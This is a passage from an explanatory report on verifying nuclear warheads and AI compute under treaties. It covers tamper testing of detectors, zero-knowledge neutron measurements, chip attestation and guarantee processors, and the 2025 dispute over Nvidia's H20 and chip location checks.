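Brotz offered this as a framework for research, and many of the comparison tools were still under study or did not exist. The comparisons he lists range from software source code to assembled circuit boards but do not cover the silicon of the programmable chip. A rigged chip could return the correct bitfile when an inspector requested it and still behave differently during the measurement.

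### Testing a device before and after the host has had it

Vavrek and colleagues took a different approach in 2024, one that does not require the inspector to understand every part of the device. Their test repeats a secret sequence of random settings after the host returns the device. A change in the chip, software or detector could show up in the results.

The test used a sodium iodide detector similar to the one in TRIS, a small caesium source and an ordinary miniature computer running Linux. Each sequence contained 100 measurements of 30 seconds each. The simulated host altered a widely used software library that the main measurement program relied on, rather than the program itself, because comparing the program's hash would have revealed a change.

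In the first attack, the altered library added about 10 per cent to the gamma-ray counts whenever the computer's clock read between 2 and 3 p.m. The inspector's random clock times ranged from 1 to 4 p.m. With the untouched system, none of the 100 comparisons exceeded the alarm threshold of 2. After the tampering, 38 did, close to the third expected to fall within the attack hour.

That test made the attack easier to detect, because the attack covered a third of the period from which the inspector drew the clock times. If the inspector had drawn 100 clock times from a whole month, the chance that at least one fell within the hour-long attack would have been about 13 per cent.

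The second attack used the data as its trigger. The altered library compared the total count with the number expected from a complete warhead, then added or removed counts to bring the two closer. During the test, the inspector's random settings for the detector's gain and pulse width changed the total, so the library adjusted counts that needed no correction. This time 70 of the 100 comparisons raised an alarm.

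Vavrek and colleagues had to raise the threshold to 4 for this second test, probably because the detector's response had drifted more between the two sequences. The first comparison on the untouched system still exceeded it, perhaps because of a detector start-up effect. In a real inspection, that false alarm could have led to an accusation of cheating.

Such drift would be a bigger problem under a treaty, because sodium iodide detectors respond differently as the temperature changes. The researchers ran both sequences in the same room within a few hours, but an inspector's equipment might spend weeks abroad between the two. Extra electronics could stabilise the signal, though they would give an attacker more to tamper with.

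A more careful host could also write a switch that reacts only to the gamma rays of weapon-grade uranium or plutonium. A test with caesium would never trigger it, so the inspector would need uranium or plutonium sources, which are much harder to bring to an inspection.

The method is least useful for information barriers, where it is most needed. It worked here because each measurement produced a spectrum with 1,024 channels to compare. An information barrier typically reveals between one and six bits, so many kinds of tampering would leave its indicator lights unchanged. TRIS also has few settings for an inspector to vary. Vavrek and colleagues are more optimistic about electronic seals and plan to try the method on the software of a fibre-optic seal. They present the method as one of several ways to make cheating harder and more expensive.

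### The claim that no accepted method exists

In the 2026 draft of his proposal, Cankaya supports his case against mutually trusted chips by quoting "one review", which says there is "no accepted method for proving the absence of vulnerabilities in an electronic system". He does not name the review, but the links in the passage suggest that he means Kemp, Danagoulian and colleagues (2016), *Physical cryptographic verification of nuclear warheads*. That is a research paper proposing a new technique, not a review of the field.

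Kemp and colleagues propose scanning a warhead to check its shape and isotopes, and protecting the results with a physical hash that needs no electronics or software. Because they are offering an alternative to electronics, they have a reason to stress the problems with electronics. The quotation's attribution is also uncertain, so it is best credited to Cankaya's draft. It is weaker evidence than a survey of decades of treaty equipment would be.

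*Warhead Verification with Neutron Beams and Electric Cryptography* (2026), which also proposes an alternative to digital electronics, reports that inspectors cannot yet fully examine digital hardware with features smaller than a thousandth of a millimetre. This is consistent with the difficulty Puschner and Dorschel had with the 28 nm chip.

But arms control has usually required less than proof that a device has no vulnerabilities. MacArthur and colleagues use a definition of authentication that requires "appropriate confidence", and New START's inspectors relied on neutron counters whose software had been tested little or not at all for tampering. The American designs were meant for a harder case, in which the inspector cannot see the measurement and a false "pass" could leave a warhead in the host's arsenal.

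## Older processors and detectors without electronics

Brotz's staged comparisons do not examine the chip's silicon, and Vavrek's before-and-after test can miss a carefully designed switch. Alexander Glaser's group at Princeton instead tried to keep modern chips away from the secret data. *Hardware Security at the Limit* (Glaser 2018) describes two ways to do this. One uses a processor so old that its makers could hardly have planned to subvert a warhead inspection. The other records the radiation in a material with no electronics and arranges the measurement so that every genuine warhead gives the same result.

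### An Apple IIe as an information barrier

Kütt and Glaser built their prototype, the IBX II, around an Apple IIe home computer from the early 1980s. Its processor, the MOS 6502, dates from the 1970s and has 4,237 transistors, while today's processors have billions. It runs at 1 megahertz, whereas the group's earlier prototype, on the Red Pitaya board, ran Linux at 866 megahertz.

Kütt and Glaser designed two cards that plug into the computer. One supplies high voltage to a sodium iodide detector. The other converts the height of the electrical pulse from each gamma ray into a number. The processor adds the pulse to one of 256 channels, then merges the channels into 12 bins and compares them with the template. Each pulse takes about 50 microseconds, and the device cannot register another during that time, so it can count at most 20,000 rays a second. At the typical rate of 2,000 a second,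 pulses overlap in about 9.5 per cent of cases.

The whole program takes up about 4,000 bytes and needs less than 1,500 bytes of additional memory. An inspector could read all of it, which is hardly possible with Linux.

In the main test, a cobalt source stood in for the genuine warhead, and the same source with a weak caesium source behind it stood in for the fake. Kütt and Glaser measured each 150 times, and the scores fell into two clearly separate groups. The device also recorded almost the same spectrum as a modern commercial system. These results show that a 1970s processor can tell a genuine item from a fake, at least with small laboratory sources. Nobody tried to rig the device, so the test provides little evidence of how well it would resist a dishonest host.

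### How much protection age gives

The case for the 6502 rests mainly on its age. A saboteur in the 1970s would have had to plant a flaw that could defeat a device nobody had yet designed, and the flaw would have had to go unnoticed for more than forty years. Kütt and Glaser find this implausible. They add that such a slow processor leaves very little room for a hidden switch in the software.

The chip is also unusually well understood. The original design files are not available, but enthusiasts have photographed the silicon, reconstructed the complete circuit and built a working replica from individual transistors. An inspector can therefore compare a chip against a reference that did not come from the host.

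Factories still make the 6502, and its current manufacturer estimates that total production may have reached ten billion. But the age of a chip made last year gives no reason to believe that it is free of tampering. The parties would have to draw on a limited stock of old chips with a believable history, including spares for random selection and dismantling.

A host could also put a new chip in an old package. The published circuits make this easier, because anyone can load a copy of the 6502 into an FPGA and add a function to it. The counterfeit could run every program correctly until it received its trigger. Kütt and Glaser planned to look for ways to confirm a chip's design with high-resolution X-ray microscopy, or to confirm its age or origin directly.

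That inspection should be far easier than the ones Puschner's team attempted. The 6502's features are about 8,000 nanometres wide, nearly 300 times the nominal feature size of a 28 nm chip, and the whole chip covers only 17 square millimetres. X-rays can also pass through a package without destroying it, so the inspector could examine the same chip that will do the measuring, though somebody would still have to guard it afterwards.

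The argument from age does not apply to the two cards, however, because they are new. One of them carries the converter that turns pulses into numbers. A trojan there could alter the readings before they reached the 6502, which would then process false data even if it worked correctly. Kütt and Glaser say that the parties could rebuild the high-voltage supply from simple components to make it easier to inspect, but the converter would need scrutiny too. A host could also interfere without touching the electronics. In their punched-card paper, Glaser and colleagues mention the worry that a host might hide a radioactive source near the detector to upset the calibration.

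Limited computing power restricts a saboteur, but it also restricts the measurements. For example, the prototype could not estimate plutonium mass the way the AVNG did. That method depends on detecting neutrons that arrive within tens of microseconds of one another, and the prototype needs 50 microseconds for a single pulse.

### A detector that is partly full

Glaser's second idea began over lunch, according to *Physicists developing novel technique that could facilitate nuclear disarmament* (2014). He told David Dobkin, a computer scientist, that he wanted to verify a warhead without learning anything about it. Dobkin replied that his field called this a zero-knowledge proof, a procedure that convinces someone of a claim and reveals nothing else.

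Glaser, Barak and Goldston worked out a physical version of a zero-knowledge proof in *Toward a Secure Inspection System for Nuclear Warhead Verification Without Information Barrier*, then published it in *Nature* as *A zero-knowledge protocol for nuclear warhead verification* (2014). A machine fires high-energy neutrons at the warhead, and detectors on the far side count those that get through. Thick or dense parts stop more neutrons, so the counts would form a highly secret picture of the inside. The method ensures that nobody ever records that picture.

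The detectors are glass tubes filled with gel that holds tiny droplets of liquid. The liquid is above its normal boiling point but has not boiled. A fast neutron can turn a droplet into a visible bubble, which stays in the gel. The tube therefore keeps a running total without electronics, and bubbles from an earlier exposure look the same as new ones.

Suppose the two parties agree in advance that a detector would collect about 1,000 bubbles with nothing in the beam. The host knows that the detector will collect only about 620 behind one part of its warhead. Before the inspection, with the inspector out of the room, the host exposes the detector to neutrons until it holds about 380 bubbles, then covers it with black tape. The measurement adds 620, for a total of about 1,000. Behind a thinner part, the host might preload 150 bubbles and the measurement might add 850. The inspector finds about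 1,000 bubbles in every detector, the number agreed in advance.

The random variation in the counts must not reveal anything either. Counts of independent random events follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the average. A total that averages 1,000 therefore typically varies by about √1,000, or 32. If the host put exactly 380 bubbles in every tube for this position, only the 620 from the warhead would vary, typically by 25. After enough measurements, the inspector could work out the 620 from this narrower spread. The host therefore varies the preload at random too, with an average and variance of 380. The two variances then add up to 1,000, so the spread matches that of an empty beam.

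### What happens to a false preload

A dishonest host could try to adjust the preload to suit a fake. Suppose the fake lets more neutrons through and adds 700 bubbles instead of 620. With a preload of 300, the total would still be 1,000.

The inspector prevents this by choosing which tube goes with which object. One object is the reference, a warhead that the inspector accepts as genuine, and the other is under inspection. The host presents two preloaded tubes for each position and doesn't know which object each will go with. The table shows the four possible totals.

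| Preload | Behind the reference warhead (adds 620) | Behind the fake (adds 700) |
|---|---|---|
| 380 | 1,000 | 1,080 |
| 300 | 920 | 1,000 |

If the host prepares one tube of each kind, the inspector pairs them as the host hopes half the time. Otherwise the totals are 920 for the reference and 1,080 for the fake. Over five rounds with fresh tubes, the chance that every pairing suits the host is 1 in 32. Two tubes with 380 each would always expose the fake, and two with 300 each would always give the wrong total for the reference. The host could compromise by using 340 in both, which gives 960 for the reference and 1,040 for the fake. A single tube is often that far from 1,000 by chance, but if 25 positions showed the same shift, their average would be more than six standard deviations from 1,000.

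Philippe, Goldston and colleagues (2016), in *A physical zero-knowledge object-comparison system for nuclear warhead verification*, extend the calculation to *n* objects, of which one is the reference. The host's best plan is to replace all the others with fakes and prepare a matching preload for each. It succeeds if the one honest preload happens to land on the reference, which has a probability of 1/*n*. If the preloads are mismatched, it can still escape when the test misses the difference, with probability *β*. Its total chance is at most

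1/*n* + *β*(1 − 1/*n*)

With ten objects and *β* at 0.1, this comes to 19 per cent. A second independent round would reduce it to under 4 per cent.

A host that cheats also gives up some of its secrecy. An inspector who sees a total of 1,080 learns something about the preload, and so about the real warhead. In an interview with Davinroy in *A Zero-Knowledge Protocol for Nuclear Warhead Verification*, Glaser called this a built-in deterrent, because a host that cheats repeatedly will eventually reveal what it wanted to hide.

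The method's greatest advantage over an information barrier is that the inspector can examine the detector after the measurement. A barrier that has processed a secret spectrum cannot leave the host's site, but a tube with 1,000 bubbles holds no secret. The inspector can count the bubbles with its own equipment, squeeze them back into droplets and expose the tube again to check that it works. For a genuine warhead, this removes the dispute over who gets the last private access. The inspector must still know that the host did not swap a tube in the meantime. *A physical unclonable neutron sensor for nuclear arms control inspections* proposes a detector whose internal structure scatters laser light in a unique pattern. The inspector records the pattern for many laser positions and angles, and later asks the host to repeat a few of these measurements.

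### Simulated tungsten and real steel

Glaser and colleagues first tested the method in computer simulations. They modelled the British Test Object, a set of nested shells that contains 7.75 kilograms of tungsten and no nuclear material, and replaced the tungsten with lead of the same shape. The lead let more neutrons through, so many detectors ended with counts above 1,000. When the test was set to reject 5 per cent of genuine objects, 60 to 65 detectors were enough to catch more than 99 per cent of the fakes.

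Smaller changes are much harder to find. A paper by Philippe, Glaser and others in the INMM workshop proceedings *Information Analysis Technologies, Techniques and Methods for Safeguards, Nonproliferation and Arms Control* (2014) simulated replacing 7 per cent of the tungsten. Detecting this with 95 per cent probability could take a total of 32,000 bubbles per detector. More bubbles help because chance variation falls from about 3 per cent of a count of 1,000 to about 0.6 per cent of a count of 32,000.

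Philippe and colleagues then ran an experiment with real neutrons. Their "warhead" was a pattern of two-inch aluminium and steel cubes under an aluminium hood, with seven bubble detectors in a row behind it. The team measured the genuine pattern and four altered ones ten times each and added up the results, for an expected total of 1,191 bubbles. For each pattern, they combined the deviations at the seven positions into a score, which should be about 7 for a genuine item.

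| Pattern under the hood | Score | Chance that a genuine item scores at least as high |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the reference | 6.60 | 47 per cent |
| Left and right swapped | 453.35 | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube added | 132.72 | Less than 1 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube removed | 87.80 | About 3 in 10^16 |
| One steel cube replaced with aluminium | 17.88 | 1.3 per cent |

The test caught the first three fakes easily. Whether it catches the last depends on the agreed threshold. A test that rejects 5 per cent of genuine items would catch it, but one that rejects only 1 per cent would let it pass. Philippe and colleagues recommend repeated tests or a stricter criterion for such cases.

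The experiment still used electronics to power the neutron source, monitor its output and count the bubbles in photographs. The team corrected for bubbles hidden behind others and also checked the counts by eye on large prints. None of these electronics have to protect a secret if the item is genuine, so each party can bring its own.

The experiment viewed the objects from one side, with neutrons of one energy and no nuclear material. It therefore did not test an obvious way to cheat, replacing weapon-grade uranium with uranium-238. The two metals stop high-energy neutrons to a similar extent and would look much alike in a radiograph. The INMM paper suggests placing extra detectors beside the object to count neutrons from fission, because the swap would reduce their number by about half. Philippe's row of seven tubes did not include these extra detectors.

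### How an honest host could leak its secrets

The zero-knowledge guarantee holds only if everything goes right. In *Zero Knowledge Protocol*, Marleau, Brubaker and colleagues at Sandia reviewed the method and found several ways an honest host could fail the test and reveal part of its preload.

If the warhead stands slightly to one side of where the host expected it, every internal edge appears as a line with too many bubbles on one side and too few on the other. If the neutron source runs for too short a time, part of the preload pattern stays visible. If the source does not run at all, the inspector sees the entire preload, which is a negative of the secret picture. Smaller errors could go unnoticed in each inspection and still add up to a recognisable pattern over many inspections.

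The inspector would naturally want to authenticate the equipment by watching it reject a fake, but the rejection would also expose the preload. Mathematical zero-knowledge proofs cope with occasional errors through repetition, which takes a computer seconds, but Marleau and colleagues estimate that a neutron measurement could take from tens of minutes to hours.

Partial remedies exist. A separate detector can monitor the neutron dose. The host can also shuffle the tubes before anyone counts the bubbles, so that the inspector learns that some totals were wrong but not where. Glaser and colleagues had already noted that their statistical tests do not need the tubes' positions. Marleau and colleagues reply that even the spread of the shuffled totals might reveal something. The host could check the results first and withhold any that went wrong, but this would undermine the inspector's random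 choice.

The reviewers still liked the random choice itself. They thought it could reduce the need to authenticate equipment and would work with other kinds of detectors.

### Two objects and one rotating mask

Marleau later developed CONFIDANTE, a system that needs no preload. Sandia National Laboratories' *Overcoming the trust barrier in nuclear weapons verification measurements* describes it as a middle ground between the host's need for secrecy and the inspector's need for confirmation. CONFIDANTE uses neutrons that the objects emit, so it needs no neutron source, but it would work poorly on a uranium weapon that emits few.

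Marleau and Brubaker explain the underlying camera in *An Implementation of Zero Knowledge Confirmation using a Two-dimensional Time-Encoded Imaging System*. An ordinary camera of this type projects a shadow pattern onto many small detectors. Theirs has only one or a few detectors, and a mask of open and blocked areas rotates around them. As the mask rotates, the count rises and falls, and a computer can turn these changes into an image.

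CONFIDANTE is designed to cancel the image out. The two objects stand on opposite sides of a rotating mask, one half of which has openings where the other half blocks neutrons. Suppose the mask lets through 60 neutrons from the first object at one moment. If the second object is identical, the mask lets through 40 from it, for a total of 100. A moment later the counts might be 30 and 70, but the total stays at 100 except for chance variation. If the objects differ, the total changes as the mask turns.

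In *Demonstration and Concept of Operations for a Zero-Knowledge Protocol Passive Imaging Measurement*, Sweany, Marleau and colleagues (2025) set an upper and a lower limit on the count. If the count crosses either limit, an alarm signals that the objects are not identical. They ran twenty laboratory trials and compared the alarm rates with a model. The rates for "negative" measurements agreed with the model within its uncertainties, and those for "positive" measurements were high enough, in their view, to encourage a host to comply with a treaty. This is a claim about deterrence, which is easier to support than a claim of near-certain detection. The team was still working to meet the acceptance requirements for using the system in nuclear facilities.

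CONFIDANTE removes the preload but still uses an electronic detector. Its protection comes from the cancellation, which happens before the detector registers anything. A badly placed object would weaken that protection, as it would with bubble detectors.

### Encryption with a piece of metal

Kemp and colleagues at MIT focused on detecting a fake warhead with the right shape but the wrong isotopes. Each isotope strongly absorbs gamma rays at its own particular energies. In their method, a gamma-ray beam passes through the warhead and then strikes a foil that contains some of the same isotopes. The foil absorbs the remaining rays at those energies and re-emits some, which a detector counts.

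Only the host knows how much of each isotope the foil contains. Suppose the detector counts 500 rays at one energy. Without a warhead in the beam, the foil might have produced 2,000, in which case the warhead absorbed three-quarters of the beam, or 1,000, in which case it absorbed half. The inspector cannot tell which from the count alone. The inspector can still measure the reference warhead and the inspected one with the same foil and compare the counts. If the counts differ by more than chance would explain, the two objects are different.

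Kemp and colleagues reported that the method could reject hoaxes with excellent sensitivity in reasonably short measurement times. In 2016, FAS's *Seeking Verifiable Destruction of Nuclear Warheads* reported that Kemp called it "the first unspoofable warhead verification system", but the evidence at that point came from simulations. *Experimental demonstration of an isotope-sensitive warhead verification technique using nuclear resonance fluorescence* later reported laboratory measurements at MIT that distinguished a stand-in for a genuine warhead from stand-ins for hoaxes. The stand-ins were much simpler than a complete weapon.

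Related work used slower neutrons instead of gamma rays, since nuclei also absorb neutrons at characteristic energies. *Nuclear Disarmament Verification via Resonant Phenomena* simulated a hollow sphere of nuclear material and estimated that measurements could take less than a second. *A physically cryptographic warhead verification system using neutron induced nuclear resonances* (2019) tested the principle in an experiment with an encrypting filter.

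Here too the secret is scrambled before it reaches the electronics, so the inspector can supply them. The 2019 paper suggests that the inspector bring several identical sets of instruments. The host may take apart all but two, and the parties use the remaining two interchangeably. The inspector can trust a detector that it built, and the host has less to fear from it because the data arrive already encrypted. The paper does not claim zero knowledge. The method is meant to protect most of the useful information, and a weapons laboratory would have to decide whether the rest mattered.

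### The need for a genuine warhead

Like template matching, all these comparisons show only that two objects match, so the reference must be a real warhead. The inspector could again choose it from a deployed missile, but the parties would then have to keep it under guard and seal.

The IBX II needs the reference warhead only once, because the punched card then stores its template. With preloaded detectors or CONFIDANTE, the reference has to be present at every inspection because no stored record replaces it. The parties have one less secret file to protect, but they have to guard a real nuclear weapon for as long as inspections continue. Marleau and colleagues saw no way to avoid needing the reference each time.

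No treaty has used either the old processors or the physical methods. When the 2014 paper appeared, Steve Fetter, a former White House official, called the idea elegant and said the main question was whether anyone could implement it. A year later, Goldston told Davinroy that there was enough money to experiment and that politicians might suddenly ask what was ready. They have not asked yet, so treaties lack such a device both because the engineering is unfinished and because there is little demand for it.

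Research has continued, including the 2026 proposal for neutron beams and electric cryptography. *Cryptographic Data Exchange for Nuclear Warheads* (2025) focuses instead on exchanging and checking records about warheads as a treaty tracks them. It notes that the physical methods often need specialised hardware and give only one-time measurements, but its own records would still need to be combined with other forms of verification.

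## AI chips that report on themselves, and the dispute over Nvidia's H20

Bubble detectors and metal foils keep a warhead's secrets out of the electronics, but a meter that counts a chip's operations directly has to involve electronics, because the computation happens there. Several proposals would have AI chips report what they are doing. They build on attestation, in which a chip produces a signed statement about its identity or the software it is running. Many commercial chips can already do this.

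### From a secret key to a signed report

Suppose that the host and the inspector agree on a program that counts the operations an AI chip carries out. The inspector has read the program and knows its hash, and now wants proof that a particular chip in the host's data centre is running it. Attestation usually takes four steps:

1. The chip receives or generates a private key during manufacture and stores it where ordinary software cannot read it. Each chip has its own key.
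2. When the chip starts up, a small program fixed in the silicon calculates the hash of the next program before running it. That program does the same for the one after it, and the chip combines the hashes into a single number, the measurement.
3. The inspector sends a new random number, and the chip signs it together with the measurement.
4. The inspector checks the signature with the chip's public key. To make sure that this key belongs to a genuine chip, the inspector also checks a certificate that the chip's maker has signed.

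Each program changes the measurement in the same way:

*M*(new) = *H*(*M*(old), *H*(program))

Here *H* is the hash calculation. If the host alters one line of any program in the sequence, the final measurement will almost certainly differ from the one the inspector expects. The random number prevents the host from resending an earlier report. Once the inspector accepts the measurement, the counting program can sign its totals too, such as 10^21 operations for one chip in a month.

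The measurement identifies the programs that the chip loaded, but it may not change if an intruder later exploits a flaw in one of them. The host also keeps the chip in its own building for years and may find a way to extract the key. In a data centre of 10,000 chips, the host could use one chip's key to falsify 0.01 per cent of the reports, but with the maker's signing key it could certify any number of chips that do not exist.

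### The maker behind the certificate

All of these checks can succeed while the report is false. The maker could certify a key stored on an ordinary computer, which would sign whatever the host wanted. It could also build a chip whose first program reports the agreed measurement regardless of what is running. The checks show only that someone with a certified key signed the report, so the inspector still has to trust the maker.

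A company that rents computers from a cloud provider may be content with that, but for rival states much depends on where the maker is based.

| Data centre | Chip maker | Main doubt |
|---|---|---|
| American | American | China, as inspector, may fear that Washington has ordered the maker to certify false reports. |
| Chinese | American | China, as host, may fear that the chip leaks data or stops working on a command from abroad. |
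| Chinese | Chinese | The United States, as inspector, may fear that Beijing has ordered the maker to certify false reports. |

A treaty between the two countries could involve all three combinations, and changing the maker's nationality only affects which side doubts the chip.

Taiwan complicates this further, because TSMC manufactures the chips that Nvidia designs in the United States. The foundry could compromise the chips even if it doesn't sign their certificates. If the factory loads the private keys, someone there could copy them. If each chip generates its own key, a saboteur would have to alter the circuit, which would be hard to detect in a modern chip. Taiwan is also not neutral ground, since Beijing claims the island and Washington sells it weapons.

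### A second processor in a sealed enclosure

In January 2024 Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers proposed using such security features for "on-chip governance" in *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report for the Center for a New American Security, an American think tank. One option was a chip that needs a regularly renewed licence to keep running. They wrote largely with American export controls in mind. The American government has less reason to distrust an American chipmaker than the Chinese government does, so winning a rival's trust was a less pressing problem.

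Aarne then worked on a design that rival states could share. In *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025), Petrie, Aarne and colleagues propose placing each AI chip in a tamper-proof enclosure with a second chip, called the guarantee processor. ARIA, a British research funding agency, commissioned the work.

The guarantee processor sits between the AI chip and everything outside the enclosure. It can read all the data and instructions that pass in either direction, and some of the AI chip's internal state. It can also encrypt and sign data. Guarantee processors in different servers could therefore act as an information barrier for computing, combining their figures privately and revealing only that a model took fewer than 10^25 operations to train.

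The enclosure protects both chips and their memory. If someone tries to open it, a circuit erases the secrets inside, including the private key that signs the reports. It could also blow microscopic fuses so that the AI chip never works again. Petrie and colleagues keep this circuit apart from the guarantee processor so that nobody can trigger it remotely.

The device can also enforce rules, for example by stopping a training run that exceeds the cap. *Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), the second part of the same study, proposes giving the guarantee processor direct access to the AI chip's data path for the strongest guarantees. It also discusses simpler designs that would be quicker to deploy but less secure.

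To keep the devices secure and their rules current, the guarantee processor could require a software update about every three months and block the AI chip if none arrived. This would worry any host, because whoever approves the updates could shut down a rival's data centres by withholding one. The proposal allows a group of states to share this power, and also considers protecting some types of work from later bans. A host would have to decide whether those protections were enough before relying on such chips for its whole AI industry.

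Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of the device is technically feasible. They expect early versions to have weaker security and support only simpler rules.

### How rivals might come to trust it

In *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, the third part of the study, Aarne and Petrie (2025) accept that publishing the design would not be enough. They suggest that an international body could start with existing security chips. But commercial designers usually plan for weaker attackers than a hostile state, and compromise on security testing to release products sooner. Open-source projects such as OpenTitan, which develops a security chip, would be a better starting point.

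Even an open design can contain a weakness that reviewers overlook. Aarne and Petrie mention long-standing speculation that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards, DES and Dual_EC_DRBG. They therefore propose that the states review every design choice together and ask for the reason behind it. If some remained suspicious, the states could design the device together from the start. Aarne and Petrie think this may be especially necessary for the enclosure, because the strength of a physical barrier is harder to prove than the properties of software.

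A third option needs less cooperation. Each of two rival blocs makes its own guarantee processor to the same specification, and all data pass through both. If their outputs differ, the device locks. A trojan in one processor could falsify the total only if the other processor produced the same false total. Because the outputs must match, neither processor could choose its own random numbers, which would also close the hidden channel that Simmons found in digital signatures.

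The arrangement has two drawbacks. Either bloc could shut down the other's computers by deliberately making its own processor disagree. Both sides would also still have to trust the mechanism that compares the outputs, and the enclosure around it. Aarne and Petrie suggest putting one enclosure inside another, each made by a different bloc. The comparison circuit would be far simpler than an AI chip, so it would be a more realistic candidate for a chip that both sides could trust.

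They also suggest that each bloc could make the enclosures for the other's AI chips. The maker would then want the enclosure to be as strong as possible, since its rival might try to open it. This would not work for the guarantee processor, because the bloc that made it could use a hidden flaw to restrict the other's chips.

Once the parties had a design, they would still have to watch the factories. Aarne and Petrie propose:

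- locking production equipment so that it can make only the approved design
- stationing representatives of each major bloc in the factories, along with cameras
- sending finished processors to randomly chosen testing centres
- giving each customer a random selection of devices, so that nobody can arrange to buy an altered batch

They would also test about one finished device in a thousand thoroughly, and photograph the silicon of some of those. If an attacker slips 1,000 altered devices into production, the sample has a 63 per cent chance of including at least one, and with 5,000 the chance is more than 99 per cent. An attacker who wanted to hide a large training run would need to alter many devices and would probably fail, if the laboratory recognised an altered one. But Aarne and Petrie note that one compromised device may be enough to steal a powerful model, and the sample would have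 only a one-in-a-thousand chance of including it.

None of this would cover AI chips that lack a guarantee processor. A state could stockpile them or make more in secret. Aarne and Petrie would require a register of chip factories, AI chips and data centres, and they expect intelligence agencies to look for anything missing from it. The processor would therefore add to conventional inspections and spying without replacing them.

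### Beijing summons Nvidia

The second case in the table, an American chip in a Chinese data centre, led to a public dispute in 2025 over the H20, a less advanced AI chip that Nvidia sold to China. The Trump administration had effectively banned its sale and then changed its mind.

Meanwhile, American politicians were looking for ways to stop smugglers from taking better chips to China. In May 2025 members of Congress introduced the Chip Security Act, which would require checks on the location of exported AI chips. In July the administration's AI Action Plan recommended exploring "new and existing location verification features". On 21 July China's Ministry of State Security warned that foreign makers might build backdoors into chips, devices or software and control them remotely. It suggested that people in sensitive posts could use Chinese chips and operating systems instead.

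Ten days later the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia. According to its statement, translated in Geopolitechs' *China Summons Nvidia Over H20 Chip Backdoor Risks* (2025), Nvidia's chips had serious security problems. The regulator said that American lawmakers had called for tracking functions in exported chips, and that unnamed American AI experts had revealed that Nvidia's technologies for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely were "already mature". It told Nvidia to explain the risks of backdoors in the H20 and submit supporting documents.

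The statement did not mention any test of an H20. Nvidia's ability to build a technology also does not show that the company has put it into a particular chip. Nvidia replied the same evening that its chips contained no backdoors and gave nobody a way to access or control them remotely.

NVIDIA argued its case at greater length in August in *No Backdoors. No Kill Switches. No Spyware*, which opposes any hardware that would let someone disable a chip without the user's knowledge and consent, because hackers could use it too. Its main example is the Clipper chip of 1993, an American encryption chip that let the government obtain the keys. Researchers found flaws in the chip, and its existence undermined confidence in the systems that used it. NVIDIA distinguishes such hardware from optional software that the customer controls, like the feature that locates a lost phone.

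Nvidia's post contains assurances and a policy argument but no technical evidence, so a Chinese engineer could not have used it to check an H20. Even if Nvidia's denial was true, the company could not easily have proved it, because a Chinese laboratory would have needed Nvidia's confidential design files to check the chip and might still have missed a well-made trojan.

Beijing may have had other reasons for the summons. On 12 August Bloomberg Government's *China Urges Firms to Shun Nvidia H20 Chips After Trump Pivot* (2025) reported, from unnamed sources, that the authorities were discouraging companies from using the H20, especially for government work. This could reflect a real fear of spying, a wish to help Chinese chip makers, or both. In 2023, before the argument about location checks, the same regulator took about seven weeks to decide that the American memory chip maker Micron had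 failed a security review, and some Chinese companies then had to stop using its products.

The dispute is good evidence that a host will object to a foreign chip if it believes the maker's government wants to track the chip, and that the maker's word will not reassure the host. It is much weaker evidence about a device that both sides have negotiated. China had no part in designing the American location checks and could not have required similar checks on chips in American data centres. The checks were meant to keep advanced chips out of China, whereas a treaty device would give China information about its rival in return. The Soviet Union also objected to the X-ray machine at Votkinsk, but it had already agreed to the machine's purpose, and the two sides settled the objections in less than a month.

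The suspicion could still affect later negotiations. Negotiators would probably find it harder to start from an existing Nvidia chip with an added reporting function than from a new joint design, however well the function worked.

### Location checks by late 2026

A chip can prove roughly where it is by answering a message quickly. No signal travels faster than light, which covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond. Suppose a trusted computer in Singapore sends a chip a random number and 4 milliseconds later receives an answer signed with the chip's private key. The round trip is at most 1,200 kilometres, so the chip is within 600 kilometres of Singapore and cannot be in mainland China. The host can make the chip seem further away by delaying the answer, but cannot make it seem closer. However, the test locates whatever device holds the private key, so a smuggler who extracted the key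 could keep it on a device in Singapore and move the chip elsewhere.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence software uses network delays in this way, combining them with other data from the chips to estimate their location, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia tightens tracking of AI GPUs in Southeast Asia*. It has been generally available since May 2026. TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026) explains that customers install an open-source program on their servers, and the program sends data to a cloud service run by Nvidia. On the two newest generations of chips, Blackwell and Vera Rubin, attestation also confirms that the parts are genuine and their configuration is unchanged.

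At first the software was mostly voluntary. In *Nvidia's new monitoring software shows where AI GPUs are running worldwide*, Jacobs doubted that it would do much against smuggling, since operators could decline to install it. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require "neoclouds" (companies that rent out AI chips) based outside the United States to use the software. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the system already covered more than 100,000 chips, and Nvidia also planned to inspect customers' sites. Nvidia had not set a date for the requirement or said exactly how it would check locations.

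Fleet Intelligence does much less than the device Petrie and colleagues describe. It has no guarantee processor to enforce a limit, and Jacobs reports that Nvidia cannot use it to disable a chip. It helps customers show the US government where their chips are, so the inspector and the maker are both American, which is the arrangement in which attestation is easiest to accept. A Chinese host would be sending an American company data on how heavily it used its chips and the connections between them. Daley warned that such details could reveal how a laboratory trains its models.

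The new requirement also partly conflicts with Nvidia's 2025 argument. The program is still software that the customer installs and can read, as Nvidia recommended then, but it is no longer optional for foreign neoclouds.

Congress, meanwhile, has moved towards a legal requirement. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved the Chip Security Act by 42 votes to none in March 2026. Its supporters presented it as a law on location verification, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*, but ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화* (2026) reported that the committee's version did not force companies to build in tracking or remote shutdown. The text quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026) also accepts periodic audits at the customer's site. Rehman, who claims no legal expertise, points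 out that a customer who knew when to expect an inspection could move chips beforehand.

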